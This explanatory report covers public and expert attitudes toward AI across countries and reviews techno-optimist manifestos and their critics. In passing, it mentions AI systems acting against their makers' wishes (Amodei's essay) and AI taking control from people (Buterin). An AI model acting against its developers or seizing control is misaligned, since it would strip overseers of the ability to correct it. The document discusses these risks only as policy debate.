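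A reanalysis, *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026), narrows the finding by separating past use of writing assistants such as ChatGPT from past use of the other four kinds of tool, which included image generators and health apps. The overall link held up, and it was strong for the other four kinds of tool, where the predicted chance of never having used one rose from 50% among people with very low quiz scores to 82% among people with very high ones. For writing assistants, the chance rose only from 27% to 35%, which was not statistically significant. That link becomes significant with the original study's control variables, so it may exist but be small. People who know less about AI seem to try more kinds of AI product, which is a weaker claim than that they are keener on AI in general.

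Careless answers might also produce this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the quiz and report using image generators and health apps, which most careful people say they have never used. Random clicking would stand out much less for writing assistants, because honest answers about them range across the whole scale. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, but these don't catch every careless respondent.

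Other studies have found the opposite, that people who know more about AI view it more favorably. *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, a study from Singapore, cites a survey across several Arab countries in which people with more objective knowledge of AI were more willing to use it in medicine. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* reports the same relationship among trainee teachers. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), however, found that people with a better understanding of AI ethics judged uses of AI less acceptable.

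Two differences between studies could explain some of the disagreement. First, many researchers ask people to rate their own knowledge instead of testing it. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) did both with teachers and found that the ratings did not match the test results. Second, the studies ask about AI used for different tasks. The Singapore review also cites a study in which people who knew more about self-driving vehicles supported them more. Driving depends more on sensing and calculation than on humour or taste, so Tully and colleagues' theory would predict that the link between low knowledge and support is weaker there, or even reversed.

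People who know little about AI don't necessarily approve of its effect on society. In the study that used the Ipsos statements, people with lower scores were slightly more willing to use AI, but they were also more afraid of its effect on humanity and thought it less capable. That is surprising given the affect heuristic, people's tendency to think that what they like is also safe. Knowledge and approval can go together, as they do among many experts. In a 2024 Pew survey, 73% of American AI experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. But people who choose to work on AI may have been optimistic about it before they learned much, and many of them earn their living from it.

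### China and the United States

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), cites Ipsos data from 2025 in which 84% of people in China and 38% of Americans said that AI products and services made them excited. Chinese respondents were also more likely to expect AI to save them time (78%, compared with 56% worldwide) and were among the most hopeful about its effect on jobs. Only 33% of Americans thought AI would improve their own job.

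Ipsos' online samples overrepresent urban, educated people, which may exaggerate Chinese enthusiasm but is unlikely to explain a 46-point gap. If the sample represented only three-quarters of Chinese adults, and the rest were no more excited than Americans, more than 70% of the country would still be excited. A tendency to agree with survey statements doesn't explain the gap either, because fewer than half of Chinese respondents agreed that AI made them nervous.

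Common explanations for the remaining gap are trust in government, economic growth, daily use of AI, official and media messages, and the fear of being left behind. The cross-country evidence for the first three is only correlational. The evidence for the last two is even weaker, because Stanford HAI's chapter on public opinion has no comparable measure of either.

#### Trust in government

People who believe that officials will deal with AI's dangers have less reason to fear it. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. The average was 54%, and trust was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%), which are also among the most optimistic countries. The chart leaves out China, so these data can't test the explanation where a test is most needed. China has binding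 rules for AI services, which may reassure people there, but that is a guess.

Trust in government to regulate AI doesn't explain Japan's optimism well. Only 32% of Japanese respondents trusted their government to regulate AI, about the same as in the United States. Yet more than 60% of Japanese respondents expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, while 67% of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs. Measured trust also depends on how the question is worded. When Pew asked Americans a similar question in the same spring, 44% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively.

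Tracking American party opinion is more informative than comparing countries, because it follows the same two groups over time. Republicans gained confidence in government regulation of AI and became less concerned about AI itself, while Democrats lost confidence and became more concerned. CBS News found the same relationship among individuals, with people who doubted that government policy would keep AI use appropriate being especially likely to expect job losses. But trust may not be the cause in either case. Party loyalty could have changed both attitudes, and a generally pessimistic person will doubt the government and fear for jobs without either belief causing the other.

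#### Economic growth

There is little evidence that faster economic growth makes a country more receptive to AI, although people who have seen new technology arrive along with rising incomes have good reason to expect more of the same. In the best available test, a comparison of 27 countries by Tully and colleagues, economic growth did not reliably predict receptivity when added to the analysis. At the upper end of their estimate's range, a country growing five percentage points faster than another would score about nine points higher on receptivity, which is small compared with the gap between China and the United States.

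A country's level of development predicted receptivity much better than its recent growth rate did. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income on a scale from 0 to 1, and a country that was 0.1 higher scored about eight points lower on receptivity. People in poorer countries may expect AI to give them things that people in rich countries already have, such as a doctor's advice or a private tutor. Still, 27 countries is a small sample for an analysis with six variables. A recent growth rate is also a poor measure of the growth a 50-year-old in Shanghai has lived through, so the result is stronger evidence against short-term growth as an explanation than against long-term growth.

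#### Daily use

In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, more than 80% of employees in China, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work. In most of North America and Europe, about half did, and fewer trusted it. This survey was also online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and educated than Nigerians in general. Its researchers say the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. But Stanford HAI also cites data on whole populations, in which people in richer countries use AI more. Online surveys of employees may therefore reach heavy users in countries where most people rarely use AI.

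Even if people in China use AI more, their use may be a result of enthusiasm rather than a cause. Evidence from the United States suggests that using AI does little to make people enthusiastic about it, since young adults there use it more than older people do, yet their opinion of it has worsened fastest.

#### Official and media messages

China's government promotes AI and controls the country's news media, so people there hear a more uniformly favourable account of it than Americans do. The United States provides a partial test of whether official promotion makes the public more enthusiastic. After Trump returned to office, the federal government became much more favourable to AI, and Republicans grew more confident in how it would handle the technology. Democrats grew less confident, and the country's overall level of concern hardly changed. If official enthusiasm makes a government's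 supporters more enthusiastic about AI and its opponents less so, it could raise national enthusiasm more in China, where no opposition party competes for people's loyalty. The Chinese government's support for AI could also make some people there unwilling to tell a pollster that they dislike it. The Ipsos figures don't show how many people have changed their minds and how many are being careful about what they say.

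#### The fear of being left behind

Chinese optimism about AI may partly reflect anxiety. An accountant in Chengdu whose colleagues have started finishing their reports with AI might take an evening course, try each new model as it comes out, and tell Ipsos that AI excites her. Her excitement would be sincere, but she might also be afraid of becoming the only person in the office who can't use AI. If many people are like her, high excitement in China may show that they feel they can't ignore AI, and it doesn't show that they think AI is safe or that everyone will share in its benefits.

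One Ipsos result is consistent with this reading. More than 80% of people in China agreed that AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years. People who dread that change would agree as well as people who welcome it, though Stanford HAI presents the figure as a sign of optimism. Against this reading, most Chinese respondents did not say AI made them nervous, and they were unusually hopeful about jobs. But someone who worries about keeping up with her colleagues might not call that nervousness about AI, so a better test would be to ask people why they use it.

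Americans seem to feel less of this pressure. Gottfried and colleagues found that most Americans who don't use chatbots are content not to. Only 2% of Americans think AI is advancing too slowly, despite years of warnings from politicians that China might overtake the United States.

#### Asian Americans

Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in the Pew survey more likely to expect AI to be good for them (41%) than bad (20%). They remained more positive after Pew accounted for sex, age, income and education. They live under the same government and in the same economy as other Americans, so national conditions can't explain this difference, even though it resembles the one between Asia and North America. Family ties abroad might contribute, and so might work in the technology industry, which Pew did not adjust for. The group also combines people with origins in many countries,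 and Pew interviewed only those who speak English.

### India's sudden nervousness

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people in India who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 points, the largest increase among the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by two points. Ipsos interviewed an average of about 770 people per country, and chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about five points in samples of that size. The true increase in nervousness may be somewhat smaller than 14 points, because the most extreme of 30 results is usually partly due to chance, but it was probably still large.

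Nervousness about AI rose sharply in India, even though the country shares several of the conditions used to explain Chinese enthusiasm. In India, 65% of people trusted their government to regulate AI, more than twice the American share. The economy was growing quickly, more than 80% of Indian employees in the Melbourne and KPMG survey used AI regularly at work, and most Indians expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated. These conditions may help explain why India is more enthusiastic than the United States, but most of them change too slowly to have caused the rise in nervousness.

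Excitement about AI didn't fall in India, so many Indians seem to have become worried about it while remaining excited. India was also one of the few countries in a survey by Ipsos and Google where more people prioritized protecting industries through regulation than advancing science and medicine with AI.

One possible cause is that millions of Indians work in software, customer support and other office services, where AI can already do many of the tasks. People who use AI at work every day can see how much of their job it can do. That might also explain why concern has risen so fast among young Americans, who use AI heavily and have most of their careers ahead of them.

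## What do AI's enthusiasts in the technology industry believe and argue?

AI experts in the United States are about three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, but more than half of them also fear that the government will regulate it too little. Opinion is more divided in the technology industry's best-known manifestos. They all predict that AI will make people much richer and healthier, but they differ on how dangerous it is and whether anyone has a duty to develop it quickly.

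### How far apart experts and the public are

The widest gaps between AI experts and the public concern work and the economy, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Its figures come from two 2024 surveys, one of each group. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes both surveys. The table includes further results from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

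| AI's effect over the next 20 years on | Experts expecting good | Public expecting good |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| The United States as a whole | 56% | 17% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| News | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

AI experts and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,260 AI researchers from around the world with the British public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Yet the three harms both groups chose most often from a list were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is loose because the researchers answered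 in 2024 and the public in 2023. In the American surveys, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. The main exception was job losses, about which 25% of experts and 56% of the public were highly concerned.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found a smaller gap between experts and the public. In April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The experts' figure is close to Pew's, but the public's is more than twice Pew's. People who agree to make forecasts about AI for a research panel are probably more interested in it than most Americans. Experts' optimism therefore looks fairly steady across the two surveys, while the size of the gap depends on which members of the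 public the researchers ask.

### Who counted as an expert

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center surveyed people in the United States who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 and who confirmed that their work related to AI. The conferences included leading research meetings, trade shows and a conference on fairness, so the group is broader than the engineers who build chatbots. Pew found email addresses for 7,933 people, and about 13% of them (1,013) completed the survey.

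O'Donovan's team wrote to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed responses from about 4% of that number. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy.

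Men are overrepresented among Pew's experts, which slightly inflates the gap between the experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

### Why experts are more hopeful

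Experts know more about AI than the public does, and some of their answers reflect this. Of the experts, 62% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and experts were also more pessimistic about lawyers' jobs. Enthusiasm alone would not produce those answers. But knowledge is a poor explanation for the 27-point difference between male and female experts, who work in the same field. Some studies of the public link knowledge of AI to enthusiasm, and others link it to wariness.

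Experts also expect much more from AI than the public does. In Pew's surveys, 74% of experts and 17% of the public thought it very likely that AI would make people more productive. Experts on the forecasting panel predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public predicted 10%. People who expect a technology to have little effect have less reason to be excited about it, so part of the gap in enthusiasm is probably a disagreement about how useful AI will be.

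Experts and the public also seem to weigh risks differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic experts and 1,100 members of the German public to rate short descriptions of what AI might do within ten years, such as creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. Experts saw less risk and more benefit. When the researchers estimated how these ratings combined into an overall judgement, benefits counted about three times as much as risks for experts and about twice as much for the public. Still, the experts' average judgement was slightly negative, partly because some of the 71 scenarios were alarming. The team recruited many of the experts through its own contacts, so they may not be typical.

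Among experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Experts use AI in work they chose, but experience with the tools probably explains less of this gap than one might think, because the American public did not become more hopeful as more people took up chatbots.

Self-selection is harder to rule out, because people who were already optimistic may be more likely to work on AI and to answer questions about it. To separate these effects from the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to survey people before they entered the field and again years later.

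Financial interest has some influence on experts' optimism. Among Pew's experts, 63% of those at private companies expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. Money doesn't seem to be the main reason, since academics were still far more optimistic than the public, only 17% of whom expected the same. Academics have a financial interest too, because their grants and job offers depend on AI's importance. But the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, and 69.8% of them expected a positive effect, a larger share than among the AI experts. Working in AI can't explain their optimism, though they may resemble experts in other ways, such as education.

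Where experts work seems to affect their opinion of the industry more than their opinion of the technology. Sixty per cent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. In the survey by O'Donovan's team, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

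Most experts don't treat their optimism as a reason to leave the industry alone, so the industry's most famous manifesto represents a minority of them on regulation. In Pew's surveys, 56% of experts and about six in ten members of the public were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Two-thirds of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey thought that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects.

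### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In October 2023 Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, set out about 5,000 words of beliefs, most of them in short sentences beginning "We believe". The argument underneath has five steps:

1. Everything good depends on economic growth, and societies that stop growing decay.
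2. Growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits, so only technology can sustain growth indefinitely.
3. Free markets guide technology better than governments do, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers.
4. Intelligence drives progress, and AI adds to it, so AI can help solve almost any problem.
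5. AI will therefore save lives, and anyone who slows it down will cause deaths.

Much of Andreessen's argument is about the past. Vaccines, electric light and better crops did solve terrible problems, and he is right that market economies spread them widely. Whether AI will follow the same pattern is harder to answer, and he mostly assumes that it will.

Andreessen's use of economics has the same weakness. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and Andreessen concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". But the estimate is an average for past innovations, and it covers only how benefits are divided. A company could pass 98% of an AI model's benefits on to its customers and still leave the world worse off if the model also helped someone make a weapon.

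Andreessen bases his argument about jobs on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. He says this guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage does mean that people will have something to trade, but it doesn't guarantee them a good price. A translator whose work AI can do for a penny a page may find that the best remaining use of her time pays less than her rent. Andreessen would answer that people have made similar predictions for 300 years while jobs and wages grew. That record is good evidence if AI leaves people with plenty of valuable work that machines can't do, as tractors did, but weaker evidence if AI learns the new jobs as fast as people do.

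In the most quoted passage, Andreessen writes that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI are "a form of murder". This supports faster development only if the lives AI saves outnumber the deaths that faster development causes, and he does not try to count those deaths. He also treats failing to save someone as equivalent to killing them, which most legal systems and many moral philosophers reject.

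Andreessen says little about danger. 404 Media quotes his description of sixty years of "mass demoralization" under names including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He calls these ideas the enemy, but says the people who hold them are not bad. Fortune (2023) pointed out that his list of enemies also includes the "know-it-all credentialed expert", and called the manifesto a defence of libertarian capitalism. Including experts seems odd, since surveys find that credentialed experts are much more enthusiastic about AI than the public is.

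Some of the manifesto is more moderate than its reputation suggests. Andreessen says that techno-optimists are not utopians and that people should test ideas against experience. He sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, although he opposes a universal basic income because he thinks people need to be useful.

### Effective accelerationism and its physics

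The founders of e/acc argued from physics in their first online posts. The best-known founder called himself Beff Jezos and later turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs a computing company. The posts begin with a theory that matter exposed to a flow of energy tends to arrange itself into forms that capture and use up more of it. On this view, life is one such form, and intelligent civilisations are a more effective one. The founders concluded that people should help civilisation grow and use more energy, and that people couldn't stop this growth anyway. They claimed no special loyalty to biological life, so they would not necessarily consider it a failure if machines carried on without humans.

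Andreessen listed Verdon's alias among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but he doesn't take the argument this far. He calls the combination of technology and markets "pro-human" and says the machines work for people. If AI ever becomes able to replace humanity, his premises provide a reason to object to the replacement, while Verdon's provide no clear one.

The physics also doesn't support the conclusion, because even if the universe favours greater energy use, that doesn't show that more of it is good. Diseases spread naturally too, and that isn't a reason to help them spread. Mike Brock, a former technology executive, makes a related objection in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*. He argues that e/acc makes human dignity less important than a cosmic goal and offers people the false choice of "accelerate or die".

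A more practical version of effective accelerationism (e/acc) doesn't rely on arguments from physics. Okolo (2025), in *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, reports that many of its supporters consider stagnation a greater danger than uncontrolled progress. For example, a society that stops inventing could be helpless against the next pandemic. But to defend this claim, accelerationists need to compare the two dangers, and moderate testing would not amount to stagnation.

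### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called *My techno-optimism*. He accepted most of the case for technology, including that delaying it does great harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could become more intelligent than people and take control from them, and he considered human extinction a real possibility.

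Buterin proposed defensive accelerationism (d/acc), the idea of speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that endanger them. Better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software would make attacks less likely to succeed. He also worried that governments might respond to AI by concentrating power, and he wanted protection that didn't depend on trusting a central authority. One of his examples was Switzerland, where mountains have made conquest difficult and helped a decentralised society survive.

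Deciding what counts as defensive is difficult. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and knowledge about viruses can help a vaccine maker or a terrorist. Buterin's approach works best for things like air filters, which are hard to turn into weapons. It gives less guidance on general-purpose AI models, which can be used for both attack and defense.

In a sequel in January 2025, Buterin went beyond favouring some technologies over others and suggested making AI's users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. If liability proved insufficient, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Many accelerationists would regard that proposal as the worst policy imaginable, but Buterin still calls himself a techno-optimist.

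### Altman and Amodei

Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Both have written hopeful essays about AI, but they also think it could be dangerous. In May 2023, both signed a one-sentence statement saying the world should take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024) observes that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, keeps improving as developers give it more computing power and data. He inferred that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might arrive within "a few thousand days" and would eventually make achievements such as repairing the climate commonplace. He expected AI to disrupt jobs but leave people with plenty to do. His main practical demand was more chips and energy, because he thought scarce AI would become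 a tool for the rich and something nations fight over. That argument gives even someone who cares mostly about equality a reason to build quickly, but it assumes that cheap AI would spread power widely, when it could instead strengthen whoever already owns the most computers.

Altman's sequel, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), was bolder about timing and clearer about danger. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was within reach, a phrase that Lewis Strauss used about electricity in 1954 and that also appears in Andreessen's manifesto. But he also wrote that developers should first learn to make AI reliably do what people want over the long term, and then make it cheap and widely available. He didn't say what they should do if AI could be made cheap and widely available before they had finished the first task.

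In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argued that they would still face limits, because cells take time to grow, clinical trials need patients, and people can refuse to cooperate. Allowing for such limits, he estimated that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, perhaps preventing most infectious disease and curing most cancers. He was less confident about politics. He saw no reason to think that AI would naturally favour democracy, and said that people would have to work for that outcome.

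In January 2026 Amodei published a companion essay about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. It covers AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, biological weapons, dictatorships that use AI to seize or keep power, and mass unemployment. He supports laws that make developers disclose their safety practices. He also wants to restrict chip exports to China, partly to give democracies time to build AI more carefully. But he considers stopping the technology unrealistic, because another company or country would continue. Critics can reasonably reply that every developer could say this about the others, and that Anthropic's own models speed up the race.

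The authors' main disagreements are therefore about danger and speed:

| Author | Is the danger real? | Is speed a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | He treats existential risk as a demoralising idea | Yes, because delay costs lives |
| Verdon and the e/acc founders | They fear stagnation more | Yes, and nobody can stop progress anyway |
| Buterin | Yes, including extinction | Mainly for technologies that protect people |
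| Altman | Yes, but he expects developers to manage it | Largely, to make AI abundant and keep democracies ahead |
| Amodei | Yes, and it is serious | No, but he thinks stopping is unrealistic |

Buterin, Altman and Amodei are all optimistic about technology and accept that AI might cause a catastrophe. They disagree mostly about whether anyone can slow AI down and who would gain power by trying.

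### Five arguments that keep returning

Altman's claim that the takeoff has already begun is an example of the argument that progress is inevitable. In the survey by O'Donovan's team, 51% of AI researchers also agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They may want to hurry something they think will happen anyway because they care who develops AGI first.

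Altman made that case in *The Washington Post* in July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian countries would, and that there was "no third option". The concern is reasonable, since a dictatorship could use advanced AI to watch and control its people. But there are other options, including an agreement between rivals to test their most dangerous systems or to slow down together. Such an agreement might fail, but anyone making Altman's argument honestly would explain why.

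The strongest version of the claim that delay causes deaths is Andreessen's statement that slowing AI down is a form of murder. This conflicts with the claim that AI's progress is inevitable, because nobody can commit murder by slowing AI down if nobody can slow it down. Andreessen partly avoids the contradiction by saying that people must deliberately push technology forward to keep growth going.

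Andreessen also argues that regulation protects incumbents. His June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* compares AI's critics to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was harmful, while the bootleggers profited from the ban. In his account, the modern bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that would shut out start-ups and freely available models. He had some reason for suspicion, because Altman had asked the Senate a month earlier for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Large companies can also afford lawyers more easily than small ones can. Yet a rule that applies only above a certain size would avoid most of this problem. Andreessen also has an interest in the outcome, because his firm makes money from start-ups.

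Some enthusiasts label their critics, which makes it easier to ignore the critics' reasons. Brock reports that e/acc supporters dismiss people who question them as "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers". Andreessen's manifesto refers to the "howling from Communists and Luddites". Even Amodei warned against "doomerism" in 2026, although he meant a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI's risks and devoted most of the essay to describing risks.

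Opponents of the industry also disparage the other side. Maréchal (2026) calls believers in superintelligence a "cult" and "kooks" in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, and Brock calls e/acc fascist. Opponents also make forecasts as confident as any in Andreessen's manifesto. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Forecasts from both sides need the same kind of evidence.

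### Measuring how executives write about AI

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to study the industry's beliefs more systematically than most accounts, which rely on a few striking quotations. The paper defines the doctrine as excessive trust in technology as a superior way to solve complex social problems. For instance, a believer sees the gap between rich and poor schools as a technical problem and expects AI tutors to fix it.

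Pérez-Urbina began with 19 powerful people in AI, mostly chief executives, technology chiefs and managing partners of investment firms. He found 32 books, articles and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. From these he chose two texts by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman.

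He then labelled their statements using two lists. One covers the doctrine's beliefs, such as the idea that technology will bring a near-utopian future, and statements that contradict them. The other covers ways of responding to concerns about AI, from proposing a solution to dismissing the concern. Each label counts once or twice, depending on how central he considers it, and he adjusts the totals for the text's length. The "adherence" score is the total for the doctrine minus the total against it. The "balance" score is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, so it ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided essay to 0.5 for a perfectly balanced one. An essay with 30 points for the doctrine and 10 against would have an adherence of 20 and a balance of 0.25.

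The average adherence was 13.4, moderately in favour of the doctrine, but scores ranged from about −23 to 55. Pérez-Urbina concludes that executives are not a single bloc. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* had the highest score, while Amodei's remarks at a 2023 safety summit had a strongly negative one. Both of Andreessen's texts were almost completely one-sided, and his manifesto was the only one of the 14 texts that never acknowledged a risk. Pérez-Urbina classes Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and a 2024 article by Suleyman as "benign techno-optimism", because they express high hopes but doubt that progress is inevitable and include solutions that aren't technological.

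Five of the seven authors became more favourable to the doctrine between their first and second texts. Pichai's score rose from −6.4 in 2020 to 28.8 in 2025, and Khosla's from −0.9 in 2017 to 32.4 in 2024. Pérez-Urbina suggests that technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and rivalry with China all contributed. However, Altman's score rose from 9.5 to 55.2 within about two months in 2024, and his beliefs are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. His first text was a newspaper article about national policy and his second a hopeful essay on his own website, so the audience and purpose probably explain most of the rise. The same could be true of Pichai, whose first text argued for regulation in the *Financial Times* and whose second accompanied a summit about AI's opportunities.

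The scoring also makes the executives look more doctrinaire than they may be. Proposing a technical solution to a concern adds as many points as dismissing the concern as ignorant, so a sentence answering worries about stolen AI models with a plan for better encryption would score the same as one calling the worries hysterical. Refuting a concern also counts as support for the doctrine, even if the refutation is correct. Authors usually answer the objections they raise, and most kinds of answer count as support. This weakens one of the paper's main findings, that 13 of the 14 texts acknowledged risks and then followed them with a response that supports the doctrine.

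Pérez-Urbina acknowledges several of these limits. He calls his weights subjective, describes the scores as a guide for closer reading, and notes that public texts may not express private beliefs. The study omits Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis because neither had published a qualifying text. The finding that executives differ is more reliable than any individual score, because the differences are large and match what the executives plainly say in their texts. The study can't show whether these texts influenced the public or any government.

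### Two critics and the optimists' replies

In *Science*, Chinasa Okolo objects to the idea that developers should accelerate AI without restraint and expect society to benefit. She favours "public interest AI", which would put fairness, sustainability and democratic accountability ahead of private profit. She does not consider it an improvement to develop powerful AI faster if the public has no say in what companies build or who gains from it.

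Andreessen would answer that markets already serve the public interest, because customers decide what is useful, competition lowers prices, and no committee could know enough to choose better. This argument is persuasive for many ordinary products, but less so when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer or when a few companies control the market. AI may involve both. Most of the researchers O'Donovan's team surveyed worried that AI's benefits and harms would be shared unequally, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Governments also sometimes serve private interests, so accelerationists can fairly ask Okolo who would represent the public and how those representatives would avoid blocking useful work.

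Nathalie Maréchal argues that many of the industry's leaders expect to create all-knowing machines, merge with them and eventually replace humanity, and that politicians ignore these ideas because they sound too bizarre to discuss. The same ideas attract enormous investment. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, was worth more than $2 trillion when she wrote in September 2026, and she says its appeal to investors depended heavily on the claim that AGI or superintelligence was close. In her view, the believers' real aim is to make most human work unnecessary and replace democracy with rule by a few rich men.

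Optimists can reply that expecting AGI doesn't make someone a cultist. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The survey defined AGI in practical terms, as a commercial system that could outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI arrived, the median expert expected it by 2050. The experts may have been too cautious. They predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, and one model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

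Maréchal is more convincing when she argues that investors and officials should not treat these expectations as settled facts, but she weakens this argument by presenting several opposed groups as one belief system. The "TESCREAL bundle", a term she adopts from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, includes transhumanists, who want to use technology to transcend human biology, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI catastrophe. People in these groups may share a belief that AI will transform the world, but some want it as soon as possible and others want to stop it, so a government could not follow all of their advice.

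## How much risk could AI's promised benefits justify?

Under most assumptions economists use, greater wealth alone justifies only a small risk of human extinction, but much longer lives could justify a large one. These conclusions assume that waiting wouldn't make AI safer. If it would, even a modest reduction in risk can be worth a year's delay, and taking future generations into account strengthens the case for waiting.

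### What a techno-optimist has to believe

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher (2022) asks whether any form of techno-optimism is reasonable. He defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. By a stance he means a set of beliefs and attitudes held over time, so brief excitement about a new chatbot wouldn't count. He is referring to technology as a whole and the good of humanity in general. An optimist of this kind may think that good already prevails, that it will in future, or both.

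The stance comes in stronger and weaker forms, which Danaher sets out roughly like this:

| Form | How far good prevails | How likely this is | Technology's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More likely than not | Important |
| Weak | By a small margin | Possible | Important but not decisive |

Someone can be a strong optimist about the size of AI's benefits and a weak optimist about their likelihood. For example, they might think AI has a slim chance of producing a wonderful world.

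Danaher argues that any version needs four premises:

1. Facts: what the world is like, or will be like.
2. Values: what counts as good.
3. Evaluation: judged by those values, the facts are more good than bad.
4. Technology: technology plays a key part in making them so.

An optimist about AI might predict that it will cure most cancers and put many people out of work. She might hold that health matters more than jobs and conclude that AI will make life good overall. A critic could agree with all her predictions and still reject her conclusion because he thinks losing one's job is worse than she supposes.

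### Five objections and a modest defence

Danaher's values critique starts from disagreements like these. Someone who prefers a simple life may not see higher incomes as progress, and much longer lives might bring boredom, or divide society between people who can afford the treatment and people who can't. Optimists can reply by showing improvement on many measures at once, as the psychologist Steven Pinker does with life expectancy, poverty, education and others. Danaher calls this "pluralistic overwhelm", because a critic who values any of those things has to admit some progress. The reply is less convincing for AI, where one very large harm, such as the loss of human control over the future, could outweigh gains on every other measure.

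According to the treadmill critique, people get used to each improvement and then want more, so technology never satisfies them for long. Danaher accepts that this happens with happiness but argues that some gains last, such as escaping poverty or a deadly illness. A person who lives to 150 is also better off than one who dies at 70, even if both complain equally often.

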